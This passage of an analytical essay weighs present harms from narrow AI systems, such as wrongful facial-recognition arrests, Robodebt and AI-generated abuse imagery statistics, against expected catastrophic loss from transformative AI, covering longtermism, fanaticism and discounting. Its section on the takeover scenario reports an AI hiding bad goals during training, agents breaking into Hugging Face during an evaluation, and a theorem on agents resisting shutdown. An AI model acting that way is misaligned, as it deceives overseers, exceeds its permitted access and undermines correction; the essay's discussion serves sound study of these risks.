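Few cases are known. In July 2024 the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, knew of at least seven wrongful arrests. By June 2026, ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026) put the number at 15, and by late September Clare Garvie of the Policing Project knew of at least 16. As with other incident counts, the rise may partly reflect more reporting, and many cases are probably unknown. OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) notes that police have only limited duties to disclose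 them, and an ACLU lawyer says some officers deliberately leave the software out of their notes.

No total for redress exists either. CBS News' *Bloomington settles lawsuit with man wrongfully arrested due to facial recognition technology* reports that the Minnesota city settled with Kylese Perryman in August 2026, but doesn't give the amount. Police had arrested him in 2021, and he spent five days in jail and 30 days on home monitoring.

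A written rule was often in place. Police in Florence, Kentucky, were supposed to treat a match only as a lead, according to a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom they arrested in 2024 for a cheque fraud he did not commit. In November 2026 a federal judge let his suit go ahead. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge found the constitution forbids arrests based on an uncorroborated AI conclusion, and that the detective could not claim immunity at this stage. The threat of personal liability may change officers' habits more than a policy manual did. But courts can develop such rules only after someone has been arrested and sues.

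### AI-made sexual images of children

In the three cases above, the harm came from public authorities using software badly. With AI-made sexual images of children, the users intend the harm, and the amount of harm can change quickly as the tools improve.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that looks for child sexual abuse material online, assessed 3,443 photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before. According to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*, 65% of the 2025 videos fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of abuse videos made without AI.

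IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) gives a total of 8,029 AI images and videos for 2025, only 14% more than in 2024. Together with the 260-fold rise in videos, this implies that the number of still images fell by about a third. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* reports that the IWF then assessed 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025. The numbers depend partly on what analysts find, but the rise in both quality and volume looks real.

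American figures need even more care. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives reports of suspected child exploitation from companies and the public. Its page *Generative AI (GAI)* shows AI-related reports rising from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. However, 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon's AI services and contained nothing investigators could act on. A later version of the page, *Generative AI*, gives more than 400,000 for 2025. That is still a sixfold rise in a year, though it counts reports, not children. NCMEC identified more than 275 direct victims in 2024 and 2025 combined.

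Delay is harmful here because people can copy the material. The IWF has found offenders sharing AI models built to depict particular known victims, so that others can make new videos of them. A child whose real abuse ended years ago may keep appearing in new material. Making and possessing such images is illegal in the UK, and the government has also banned adapting AI models to create them. Those laws can reduce the supply, but once a model has spread, no authority can be sure of deleting every copy.

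### The case for serving present victims first

Supporters of putting present victims first often begin by arguing that present harms are certain. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) sorts AI risks into observable ones, such as bias, and speculative ones, such as misaligned superintelligence, and wants governments to deal with the observable ones. Part of his case, written in November 2025, was that AI showed no sign of speeding up its own development, but a year later METR attributed most of Anthropic's faster progress to AI doing research work. He also counts 300 million jobs "at risk" among the observable risks, though that figure is a forecast.

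Still, the argument has some merit, because Australia is known to have sent out false debts, whereas the probabilities that Loi and colleagues distrust are experts' personal judgements.

The reply is that an uncertain harm still counts, and that ignoring it also relies on a guess. Certainty about past harm doesn't make the benefit of a new policy certain. Florence's rule against relying on a match alone, for example, did not protect Osorio. That certainty best supports compensation. A government that took money unlawfully owes it back, even if another use of the money might do more good.

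Another argument is that present victims are identifiable. Lipps can explain what happened to her and ask for help, and many people feel that turning her away would be worse than failing to reduce a risk to strangers. A defensible version of this argument is that policies should be justifiable to each person they affect. It is hard to justify to someone in jail that she was left there because the money was used to lower everyone else's risk by a tiny amount.

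But a statistical victim, someone who will predictably suffer though nobody can identify them yet, is no less a victim. Narrow systems have statistical victims too. When ministers received warnings about Robodebt, nobody could have named most of the people who would get false debts the following year. That we can name Lipps is a reason to release and compensate her, but it is no reason to put preventing the next false match ahead of preventing any other harm to an unknown person.

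Transformative AI also threatens people alive today, not only distant generations. About 130 million people are born each year, so roughly 85% of the people alive ten years from now are alive today. In the running example, the chance that transformative AI arrives within ten years is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%. If its arrival carries a 5% chance of catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe within the decade is about 2.3%. If the catastrophe killed everyone, each person alive now would face roughly that chance of dying in it. That individual risk is not tiny, but the amount by which a particular project could reduce it may be. For example, lowering the chance of catastrophe on arrival from 5% to 4.9% would reduce each person's ten-year risk by about 1 in 2,200.

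The fairness argument starts with who is harmed. Robodebt fell mainly on poor people. The ACLU noted that nearly all of the people arrested in the seven face-recognition cases known in 2024 were Black. In The Boston Globe in 2023, Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini objected to treating future risks as if they took priority over harms like these. Both were fellows at the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the statement on extinction, so people who did not dismiss the larger risk also raised this objection.

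Fairness can justify giving extra weight to losses among the badly off. This can decide a close comparison, but it doesn't show that present harms should always come first. Suppose an organization must choose between preventing 4 units of harm to poor families and preventing 10 units of expected loss spread evenly over everyone. If it gives the families' losses triple weight, it should help them, because 12 is more than 10. But that weight wouldn't change the decision if the other option prevented 100 units. Poor people would also die in an extinction, and they would probably have the least protection in a lesser upheaval.

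Loi and colleagues would keep violations of basic rights out of any such weighting. Their position is strongest when applied to the authority committing the violation. Australia's government did not need to compare Robodebt with superintelligence before deciding whether to stop sending unlawful debts, and stopping required little of the money or expertise that research on advanced AI needs. The argument is weaker for a foundation that caused none of the harm and is deciding whom to help. People at risk from transformative AI also have rights, and a company that exposes them to a serious chance of death without their consent may be violating those rights now.

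The arguments are therefore much more useful for deciding what the Dutch and Australian governments owed than for ranking everything a foundation might fund. A government should stop its own unlawful systems and compensate the victims even if it thinks transformative AI is the bigger danger. When choosing how to prevent future harm, it still has to compare how many people each option would help and by how much.

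### From particular systems to a total

Robodebt is the only one of these cases that allows a reasonable estimate of the harm from a year of delay, at around 110,000 people affected and A$440 million in false debts. As an example of how such an estimate can inform a decision, suppose that in 2016 an independent legal review would have cost A$5 million and had a 10% chance of ending the scheme a year earlier. Its expected benefit would have been to spare 11,000 people and prevent A$44 million in false debts, which would have been good value even before counting the distress and the deaths. A similar calculation for face recognition would require the number of police searches and the number that lead to a wrongful arrest, including unreported ones.

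These cases can't be added together to get the total harm from narrow AI, because their harms are counted in different units (people, money, and images). Robodebt shouldn't be included if the question is about machine learning. Scandals are also a poor sample, because they become famous for being unusually harmful. A public body would do better to estimate the yearly harm from the system it is considering fixing.

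## The expected-loss argument for transformative AI and its critics

Transformative AI does not exist yet, so nobody can measure its harm. People who want to put it first instead estimate its expected loss in a given year by multiplying the chance that it arrives that year, the chance that it then causes a catastrophe, and the number of people who would die. They argue that if this expected loss is much larger than the loss from narrow systems, transformative AI should come first, even though the catastrophe may never happen.

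In the running example, suppose the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive. With a 6% chance of arrival, the expected loss in a year is 0.06 × 8 billion × p, or 480 million times p. At the example's p of 5%, that is 24 million deaths. If narrow systems cause a loss equivalent to 10,000 deaths a year, the two losses are equal when p is 10,000 divided by 480 million, or about 1 in 48,000. Someone who is 99.99% sure that transformative AI won't cause a catastrophe would still have to put its expected loss at nearly five times that of narrow systems.

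That lopsided result comes mostly from the size of the catastrophe. Here, killing everyone equals 800,000 years of harm from narrow systems, but the example's original units set the catastrophe (L) at only 1,000 years of that harm (F). With those units, the expected loss in the first year is 30 units against 10, and the two are equal when p is 1 in 60.

### How much of each loss work can prevent

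A large expected loss is a reason to spend money only if the money would reduce it. Suppose a grant could prevent 30% of the loss from narrow systems, or 3,000 deaths a year. Spent on transformative AI, the same grant might reduce the expected loss by only 0.03%, a thousandth of that share, by lowering p from 5% to 4.9985%. That would still avert 7,200 expected deaths a year. But the two uses of the grant would now avert the same number of expected deaths at a p of about 1 in 48, or 2%, instead of 1 in 48,000. If the share were ten times smaller again, the grant would avert only 720 expected deaths a year, and the money should go to reducing harm from narrow systems.

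The share of the risk that can be averted therefore matters as much as p. Two people who both put p at 5% can still rank the two problems differently, because one thinks a research grant would lower p by a thousandth of a percentage point and the other thinks it would do nothing. Experience can't easily settle their disagreement, because nobody could detect such a small fall in p.

The comparison also holds over longer periods if both kinds of work have lasting effects. If transformative AI has a 6% chance of arriving each year, the average wait is about 17 years, and the narrow-system grant would avert about 50,000 deaths in that time. A permanent cut in p would apply whenever transformative AI arrived, so it would avert 120,000 expected deaths, still 2.4 times as many. That ratio would change if the effects of one kind of work faded sooner, or if later deaths counted for less.

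### The version that counts future generations

The most ambitious form of the argument counts everyone who might ever live. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the view that the most important thing about anything we do now is how it affects the distant future.

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) state the argument more briefly in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. They suppose a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for the billion years that Earth remains habitable, with 10 billion people living in each century, which gives an expected 100 trillion future people. They also claim that joy and suffering matter equally whenever they occur, and that some actions have predictable effects even that far ahead because certain states of the world, such as extinction, tend to last once they begin. Control of human affairs by AI systems could be another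 such state, since software can outlast any machine it runs on.

They then imagine £1 billion of grants that lower the chance of a catastrophic AI outcome by 0.001 percentage points. With 100 trillion people at stake, each £10,000 does as much good as saving 10,000 lives, compared with about 4 for the best short-term charities. But nearly all of this advantage comes from people who don't exist yet. If only the 8 billion people alive now count, the same grants save 80,000 lives in expectation, or 0.8 per £10,000, which is a fifth of what those charities achieve.

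The number of future people is itself a guess. According to Thornley's *Summary* of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill consider 10²⁴ a reasonable minimum, which is 10 billion times as many as 100 trillion. The larger figure allows for some chance that humanity settles space or creates digital minds. Greaves and colleagues left those possibilities out of the smaller figure to be conservative. The two figures therefore don't contradict each other, but the result depends heavily on which possibilities a philosopher includes.

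Some people deny that it is a loss if a future person never exists. On a person-affecting view, we should make people's lives good but have no reason to create more good lives, so extinction is bad mainly for those who die in it. Greaves and MacAskill reply that this view still gives a reason to work on superintelligence, because a badly designed one might lead to a future with vast numbers of bad lives, which nearly everyone thinks are worth preventing. This is a good reply for AI in particular, but it relies on a scenario whose probability is even harder to estimate than that of extinction.

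Someone who accepts the argument need not apply it to every decision. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad (2021) suggests that the far future determines the best option in fewer decisions than many longtermists suppose. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney find that the standard arguments establish only a minimal version of longtermism, and leave open whether a more expansive one is correct. A foundation could therefore accept that a few projects on transformative AI are the best use of its money today without concluding that the hundredth such project would also be a better use than fixing a welfare algorithm.

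### The version that counts only people alive now

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, object that the longtermist argument would justify policies a democracy would not accept. If losing future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, a government should accept extreme costs to reduce the risk even slightly. It might pay researchers large salaries to stop working on risky technologies, or build sealed underground colonies whose residents would train to restart civilisation. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care, and voters would soon remove it from office.

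They argue instead from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Their example is a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion. They assume that it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe, one that kills at least 5 billion people, by 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then runs as follows:

- World population will stay below 9 billion over the decade, so an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5 in 9.
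- Cutting the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 points therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that is 181,500 lives.
- US agencies put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, based on what people will pay for them. At the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, $7 million per life saved, the programme is worth $1.27 trillion.
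- Discounting that sum at 7% a year for ten years, the highest rate in official guidance, leaves $646 billion.

About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive today, so the programme passes the test even if benefits to foreigners and future generations are given no weight.

The argument's weak point is its estimate that the programme would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley claim that, in a large set of possible worlds that fit what we know about ours, the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000. They call this a low bar and admit that a full defence would need more space. The programme also includes very little on AI. Of the roughly $320 billion in their breakdown, at most $10 billion goes to AI safety and governance, and most of the rest is for pandemics.

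Their figures still give a threshold for the AI part alone. If lowering the decade's risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then $10 billion of AI work pays for itself if it lowers that risk by about 1 in 65,000. That seems achievable, but nobody has shown that a particular set of AI projects would do it.

Passing a cost-benefit test also doesn't show that a project should come first. The benefits of the American programme are 1.6 times its cost on cautious assumptions, and more than 20 times on the assumptions its proponents find more reasonable. The imagined legal review of Robodebt would have prevented nearly A$9 of false debts for each dollar it cost. It is hard to compare saving statistical lives with preventing wrongful demands for money from poor people. But a government would have good reason to fund both projects, and would have to rank them only if it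 couldn't afford both.

### What existing people would lose by delay

The calculation so far includes only the dangers of transformative AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also counts its potential benefits to people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent many of these deaths. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

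In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately would raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, since (1 − 0.97) × 1,400 is slightly more than 40. This threshold depends heavily on the medical assumption, and would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years.

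In Bostrom's later models, people can wait while safety research lowers the risk. The best delay is usually short, from a few months to several years, and is longer when the initial risk is high and research reduces it slowly. Bostrom also assumes that researchers learn fastest once they can study the finished system, so for many parameter settings the best plan is to develop the system quickly and pause before using it widely.

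In the running example, each percentage point of p represents 80 million lives. About 62 million people die each year from all causes. If superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, then as a rough estimate, delaying it by a year would be worth it for existing people only if the delay lowered p by at least about 0.8 percentage points.

This is a serious objection to slowing AI down, at least for those who count only existing people and share Bostrom's hopes for medicine. It is a much weaker objection to spending money on safety, because research that lowers p faster would also shorten the delay he recommends. Many existing people also want their children to have children, or want human culture to continue, and a calculation in life-years leaves those wishes out. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse this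 stance all things considered, and that he was isolating one element of a complicated ethical question.

### Estimates of p have no track record

Transformative AI has never arrived, so nobody can check an estimate of p against past cases, which is why Loi and colleagues distrust such estimates. Even short-term forecasts about AI have been poor. Shulman and Thornley note that by June 2022, the best results on two of four AI benchmarks were outside the 90% confidence intervals that forecasters had given less than a year earlier. Forecasters can learn from these errors, but they could not learn from failing to predict extinction.

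Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ widely. The median machine-learning researcher in a 2022 survey by AI Impacts gave a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote a report on AI takeover, put the risk above 10% by 2070. He gave a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI system would be feasible by then, which implies a risk above 15% if it is. Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* gives a 10% risk over a century, based on a 50% chance of human-level AI and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, consider catastrophe almost certain.

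| Source | Stated risk | Implied p |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 (median) | 5%, extinction or permanent disempowerment | about 5% |
| Ord, 2020 | 10% over a century | 20% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | more than 10% by 2070 | above 15% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | almost certain if anyone builds it | close to 100% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | more than 10% within ten years | above 10% |

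The survey is the only row that does not come from people known for worrying about the subject, but Shulman and Thornley warn that in an earlier survey, researchers' answers changed implausibly when the question was reworded slightly. Only 10% of those invited answered AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, and people who find the subject important may be more likely to reply. Sceptics often criticise the arguments without giving a probability, so a list of stated values probably overrepresents people who are worried.

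Shulman and Thornley reply that analysts can still estimate the risk without a track record, using near misses, statistical models and trends in what AI can do. They concede that their estimates are more speculative for AI than for nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, because those already exist. Their better point is that the estimates don't need to be accurate, since it is often enough for the risk to be above some low value.

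The strength of that reply depends on the avertable share. Someone might think there is a 90% chance that the worriers are wrong and p is zero, and a 10% chance that they are right and p is 5%. Her overall p is then 0.5%, or 1 in 200. This is 240 times the 1 in 48,000 at which the expected losses are equal, so her doubts hardly affect that comparison. But it is well below the 1 in 48 threshold that applies if work on transformative AI prevents only a thousandth as large a share of the harm as work on narrow systems does. In that case she should put narrow systems first, unless she has good reason to expect better estimates soon and decides to wait for them.

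### Small chances of vast losses

The next objection is that multiplying losses by their probabilities favors a tiny chance of saving people over a near-certain chance of saving a few, provided the tiny chance would save enough people. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Thornley gives the example of spending $1 billion for a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, when the same money would almost certainly help many people now.

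Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most pressing objections to their view and give two replies. The first is that rejecting fanaticism also has implausible consequences. Suppose you can save a million people for certain. Most people would trade that for a 99.9% chance of saving ten million, and then trade that for a slightly smaller chance of saving a hundred million. After ten thousand such trades, the chance of saving anyone is below 1 in 20,000. To avoid this, you have to refuse one of the trades, which means claiming that lowering the chance of success by a tenth of a percent outweighs saving ten times as many people.

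Their second reply is that the probabilities may not be small enough for the problem to arise. That is true of p, because few people would call it fanatical to respond to a 5% chance of death. It is less clearly true of the effect of a particular grant. A grant that lowers p from 5% to 4.9985% changes the outcome in about 1 in 67,000 cases.

Governments routinely respond to risks of that size. A road-safety rule that lowers each American's risk of death by 1 in 10,000 is an ordinary candidate for cost-benefit analysis. Such a rule would almost certainly save about 33,000 people, because the individual risks are largely independent. But an AI programme that lowers everyone's risk by the same amount would save everyone or, far more probably, nobody. Someone who wants to be confident of having helped can consistently accept the road rule and reject the AI programme. For each citizen, though,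 the two are equally good, because both lower her risk of death by the same amount. A donor's wish to achieve something visible is a poor reason to leave other people exposed to a risk they would pay to reduce.

The objection is much more damaging to the version that counts future generations. With 10²⁴ future lives at stake, a 1-in-10²⁰ chance of preventing extinction is worth as much as saving 10,000 people for certain. No one can tell a chance of 1 in 10²⁰ from zero, so almost any project with a story about the far future could claim funding. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the chance must be at least 1 in 800,000 to be worth as much, which is still small but large enough that people can sensibly argue about whether a project reaches it.

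### When a high risk makes reducing it less valuable

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that reducing existential risk is often less valuable for the long-run future when the risk is high. If humanity faces a high risk in every century, surviving this one is likely to extend its future only briefly.

His simplest model gives each century of human existence the same value and the same chance of extinction. If humanity survives this century, it can expect about five centuries' worth of value, counting this one, when the risk is 20% a century, and fifty when it is 2%. Halving the risk for this century alone is worth half a century in both cases, because cutting it from 20% to 10% adds a 10-point chance of five centuries, and cutting it from 2% to 1% adds a 1-point chance of fifty. A higher starting risk makes the cut bigger but the expected future shorter, and these effects cancel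 exactly. In this model, no reduction in this century's risk alone can be worth more than one century of human existence.

Pessimism about risk lowers the value of cutting it by a given number of percentage points. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 19% is worth a tenth as much as cutting it from 2% to 1%. Thorstad then tries assumptions that should favour the longtermist. In one, the value of a century grows with the square of time, so the tenth century is worth a hundred times as much as the first. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 4.5 present centuries if the risk is 20% a century, and almost 50,000 if it is 0.2%. In another, value does not grow, but the risk in every century falls by a tenth. That is worth only five-ninths of a century if the risk starts at 20%.

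The longtermist argument does survive if we are in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the same cut is worth 2.8 centuries, and if it lasts fifty, 0.1. Thorstad compares this to facing a 20% daily chance of death. Someone who faces it only for a weekend should do all they can to survive, but someone who faces it for a year will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

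Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall so far so soon. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail on how. Greater unity between countries, for example, could make decision-makers care about more people, but several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so their concern could grow by no more than about twenty times. Leopold Aschenbrenner built a model in which danger grows with consumption, but richer societies spend more on safety until the risk almost disappears. Thorstad objects that the risks people worry about most come from new technology rather than consumption, and that countries tend to leave each other to pay for global safety.

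An obvious reply is that transformative AI may itself end the dangerous period. Thorstad sets this reply aside in a footnote, saying it raises too many questions for one paper. Bostrom, for instance, expects that a well-designed superintelligence could help countries avoid war and defend against new bioweapons. The running example already treats the danger as temporary, with a single 5% chance of catastrophe when AI arrives instead of a new chance every century. But this reply makes the longtermist case depend on AI going very well in the 95% of cases where it avoids catastrophe. If AI instead leaves behind many powerful systems and competing governments, the risk could stay high, and Thorstad's calculation would apply.

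His argument matters less for ranking transformative AI against narrow systems than it first appears. He disputes that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, but allows that it may still be valuable. In his simplest model, cutting this century's risk by one ten-thousandth of its level is worth a ten-thousandth of a century of human existence. If about 10 billion people live in a century, that is roughly a million lives, as many as the narrow systems in the example would kill in 100 years at 10,000 a year. The version of the expected-loss argument that counts only people alive now is unaffected, because it does not rely on distant centuries.

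### Doubts about the takeover scenario

All these calculations take p as given. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions one of the main reasons for thinking it is high. He starts from Carlsmith's argument, which has six premises:

- It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act.
- People will have strong incentives to build them.
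- Building aligned systems will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
- Some misaligned systems will seek power over humans.
- This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
- That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The third and fourth premises rely on instrumental convergence, the claim that power is useful for almost any goal and that intelligent agents will therefore tend to seek it. Thorstad accepts that power is useful. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The takeover argument requires AI systems to care so little about anything else that they would permanently disempower humanity, which is a far stronger claim than that they sometimes seek resources.

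Supporters point out that AI systems often learn the wrong goal. An agent that learned to open chests with keys, for example, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that gives every living person tumours in order to test cancer cures faster. Thorstad replies that the real cases involve simple systems and small errors, and that language models understand what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

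An AI system's refusal to infect people when a philosopher asks is weak evidence about its motives. Shulman and Thornley describe how a powerful system with bad goals would have reason to behave well in training and hide those goals until it could no longer be stopped. Such a system would also refuse the philosopher's request. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face are a more useful test, because nobody had asked them to do it. But they were trying to do well on an evaluation, which is very different from seeking control of humanity.

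Thorstad also examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In one of their examples, an agent can shut down permanently or enter a room with several places to go, each with a reward. Most ways of shuffling the rewards among the places make entering the room better than shutting down, because the room offers more chances of a high reward. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would generally resist shutdown and gather resources at the expense of others.

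Thorstad argues that this theorem shows at most that an agent would avoid being switched off, and that concluding it would take over the world requires another argument. He also thinks the result is too easy to reverse. If designers replaced the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent could only count sheep, the same theorem would imply that most agents would choose to go there and never leave. He adds that we learn little about trained agents by shuffling rewards at random, since most ways of shuffling his own values would make him rob old ladies, yet he was never at serious risk of turning out that way.

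The last of these points seems the strongest. The theorem describes all possible goals, whereas p depends on the goals that training actually produces. That also limits Thorstad's own case, because he gives no evidence that training reliably produces good goals in systems much more capable than today's. He has weakened two arguments for a high p but has not shown that p is low, and catastrophe could also come by other routes, such as the gradual build-up of smaller disruptions that Kasirzadeh describes.

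Moderate doubts of this kind can still change a ranking, because the probabilities of the premises multiply. If transformative AI arrives, Carlsmith's first two premises are more or less settled, and the chance of catastrophe by this route is the product of the other four probabilities. Giving each of the four 50%, assuming the ones before it are true, makes p about 6%, while giving each 30% makes it 0.8%. Both are far above 1 in 48,000, but only the first is above 1 in 48. Thorstad writes that doubts about these threats may make work on other problems, including AI's immediate harms, relatively more attractive. That follows if safety work prevents only a small share of the loss. If it prevents a share even a tenth as large as work on narrow systems does, the break-even p is about 1 in 4,800, and he would need something close to a refutation to change the ranking.

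## Discounting harms that arrive later

Most of the calculations so far count a death in 2040 as heavily as a death this year. Governments usually give later costs and benefits less weight by applying a discount rate (r), the rate at which that weight falls with each year of delay. Ord's forecast for transformative AI reaches even odds in 12 years' time. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a loss of 100 units at that point counts as 70 units now.

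In the simplest version of the running example, the discount rate has no effect on which harm is larger, so discounting does not favour work on narrow systems even though their victims are suffering already. The rate does matter if narrow-system harm grows or if the catastrophe's harm includes harm to later generations. But over the next decade or two it usually matters much less than the chance of catastrophe (p).

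### Why a later loss might count for less

People discount later losses for three reasons that are easy to confuse. Pure time preference gives later welfare less weight only because it is later. The wealth effect is the expectation that people will be richer, so that losing £100 will hurt them less. The third reason is that a later loss may never come, perhaps because someone solves the problem first.

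The wealth effect applies to money much more than to pain or death. Greaves and colleagues count joy and suffering equally whenever they occur, but they still accept that a pound today is worth more than a pound in ten years, because people expect to be richer by then and an extra pound matters less to a richer person. A week in jail after a false facial recognition match will be about as bad in 2040 as it is now, however much the economy has grown.

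The British government has faced this difference in health spending. The Treasury, its finance ministry, used a special rate of 1.5% for health because it considered the wealth effect irrelevant there. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study that the Treasury commissioned, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended putting a money value on health in each future year, then discounting it at the same rate as everything else. That value could rise by about 2% a year, which would make the result nearly the same as using the special rate. If the value of preventing a death rises by 2% a year and the discount rate is 3%, a later death loses only about 1% of its weight for each year of delay.

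An analyst also learns little from growth in average income about the people who bear a particular loss, such as Robodebt's mostly poor victims. Freeman and Groom would adjust the size of the loss to account for poverty and leave the discount rate unchanged. On their figures, a loss counts 2.4 times as much as the same loss to someone with twice the income.

### Ramsey's formula

A formula named after the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey combines pure time preference and the wealth effect:

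r = δ + μg

- δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference.
- μ (mu) measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If μ is 1, doubling what someone can spend halves the value of an extra pound to them.
- g is the expected yearly growth in consumption, or spending, per person.

Until October 2026, the Treasury set δ at 0.5%, μ at 1 and g at 2%, then added 1% for catastrophic risk, for a total of 3.5%. Freeman and Groom thought the growth figure was out of date because it came from 1949 to 1999, and lowered it to 1.5%. They raised μ to 1.25 and kept δ at 0.5%. They also subtracted 0.5%, because people have reason to save more if a rare disaster, such as a very deep recession, might leave them much poorer. That gives 0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%. They rounded it to 2% after comparing it with government bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidance.

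A final 1% for risk brings the discount rate to 3%. The average public project tends to bring the most benefit when the economy is doing well, which is when people need it least. The opposite is true of projects that protect society from severe disasters, such as preparing for pandemics or preventing the largest terrorist attacks, so Freeman and Groom recommend a rate of only 1.5% for them. Work to prevent an AI catastrophe seems to belong in this category.

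Growth accounts for most of the discount over the periods that matter here. In the 12 years to Ord's median, growth of 1.5% a year would make people about 20% richer, so an extra pound would be worth about 20% less to them. Pure time preference of 0.5% a year would reduce its value by only about another 6%.

For transformative AI, a discount rate taken from Ramsey's formula is only a rough guide. If an AI catastrophe kills people, they will not be richer later, and if AI goes well, the economy may grow far faster than 1.5%. Freeman and Groom advise against using a standard discount rate for the largest and most complex projects, partly because these can change the economy's growth rate. They want analysts to estimate the effects on people's welfare directly.

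### The dispute over pure time preference

Cowen and Parfit (1992), in *Against the Social Discount Rate*, argued that lateness has no moral importance in itself. Later events are often less certain and often happen to richer people, but analysts can allow for each of those facts separately, and neither changes by a fixed percentage every year. They compared time with space. Events farther away are often harder to predict too, yet nobody thinks an injury matters less for each extra mile between the victim and the person who caused it.

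Greaves and colleagues give a simpler case. You can save one person from torture in ten years or two people from torture in a hundred years, and nothing else depends on your choice. They think you clearly should save the two. Most people would probably agree, but the example only rules out pure time preferences above about 0.8% a year, so it doesn't rule out the British 0.5%. That rate looks much worse over longer periods, because it makes one death today count as much as 147 deaths a thousand years from now.

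Some economists defend pure time preference on democratic grounds. Citizens care more about the near future, and a government that spends their money should arguably respect that. Cowen and Parfit answered that whether most people want a policy is a different question from whether it is right. Respecting the public's preferences also requires knowing what they are, and Freeman and Groom found few good estimates. They kept the rate at 0.5%, based on the best available evidence and expert opinion, while acknowledging the view that it should be zero.

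In *Discounting, Morality, and Gaming* (1999), the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that people may give some priority to themselves over later generations, because morality cannot demand that one generation give up most of its income. It might have to if all generations count equally and an investment made now benefits every later one. Suppose that sacrificing one unit of welfare today would produce 0.01 units every year forever. With no time preference, the total gain exceeds the sacrifice after a century and keeps growing, so people today should make every such sacrifice they can, whereas with a pure time preference above 1% a year they should make none.

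Cowen and Parfit replied to this kind of argument that a limit on sacrifice doesn't make later suffering any less bad. That seems right, and the limit can be stated openly instead of hidden in the discount rate. They also argued that people may favour those close to them when giving benefits, but that this doesn't excuse inflicting grave harm on others. Releasing a dangerous AI system looks more like inflicting a harm than withholding a benefit.

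The dispute over pure time preference has little practical effect for people alive today. A rate of 0.5% a year reduces the weight given to a loss ten years away by about 5%.

### Official rates in the US and the UK

In 2023 the Biden administration replaced the two discount rates that American agencies used to assess regulations, 3% and 7%, with a default of 2%. According to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, the 3% rate applied to effects on consumption and the 7% rate to effects on investment. President Trump issued an executive order to return to the old guidance. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the Office of Management and Budget, which issues the guidance, did so in February 2025. Cordes (2026), one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, argued for updating the guidance again in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is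 Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

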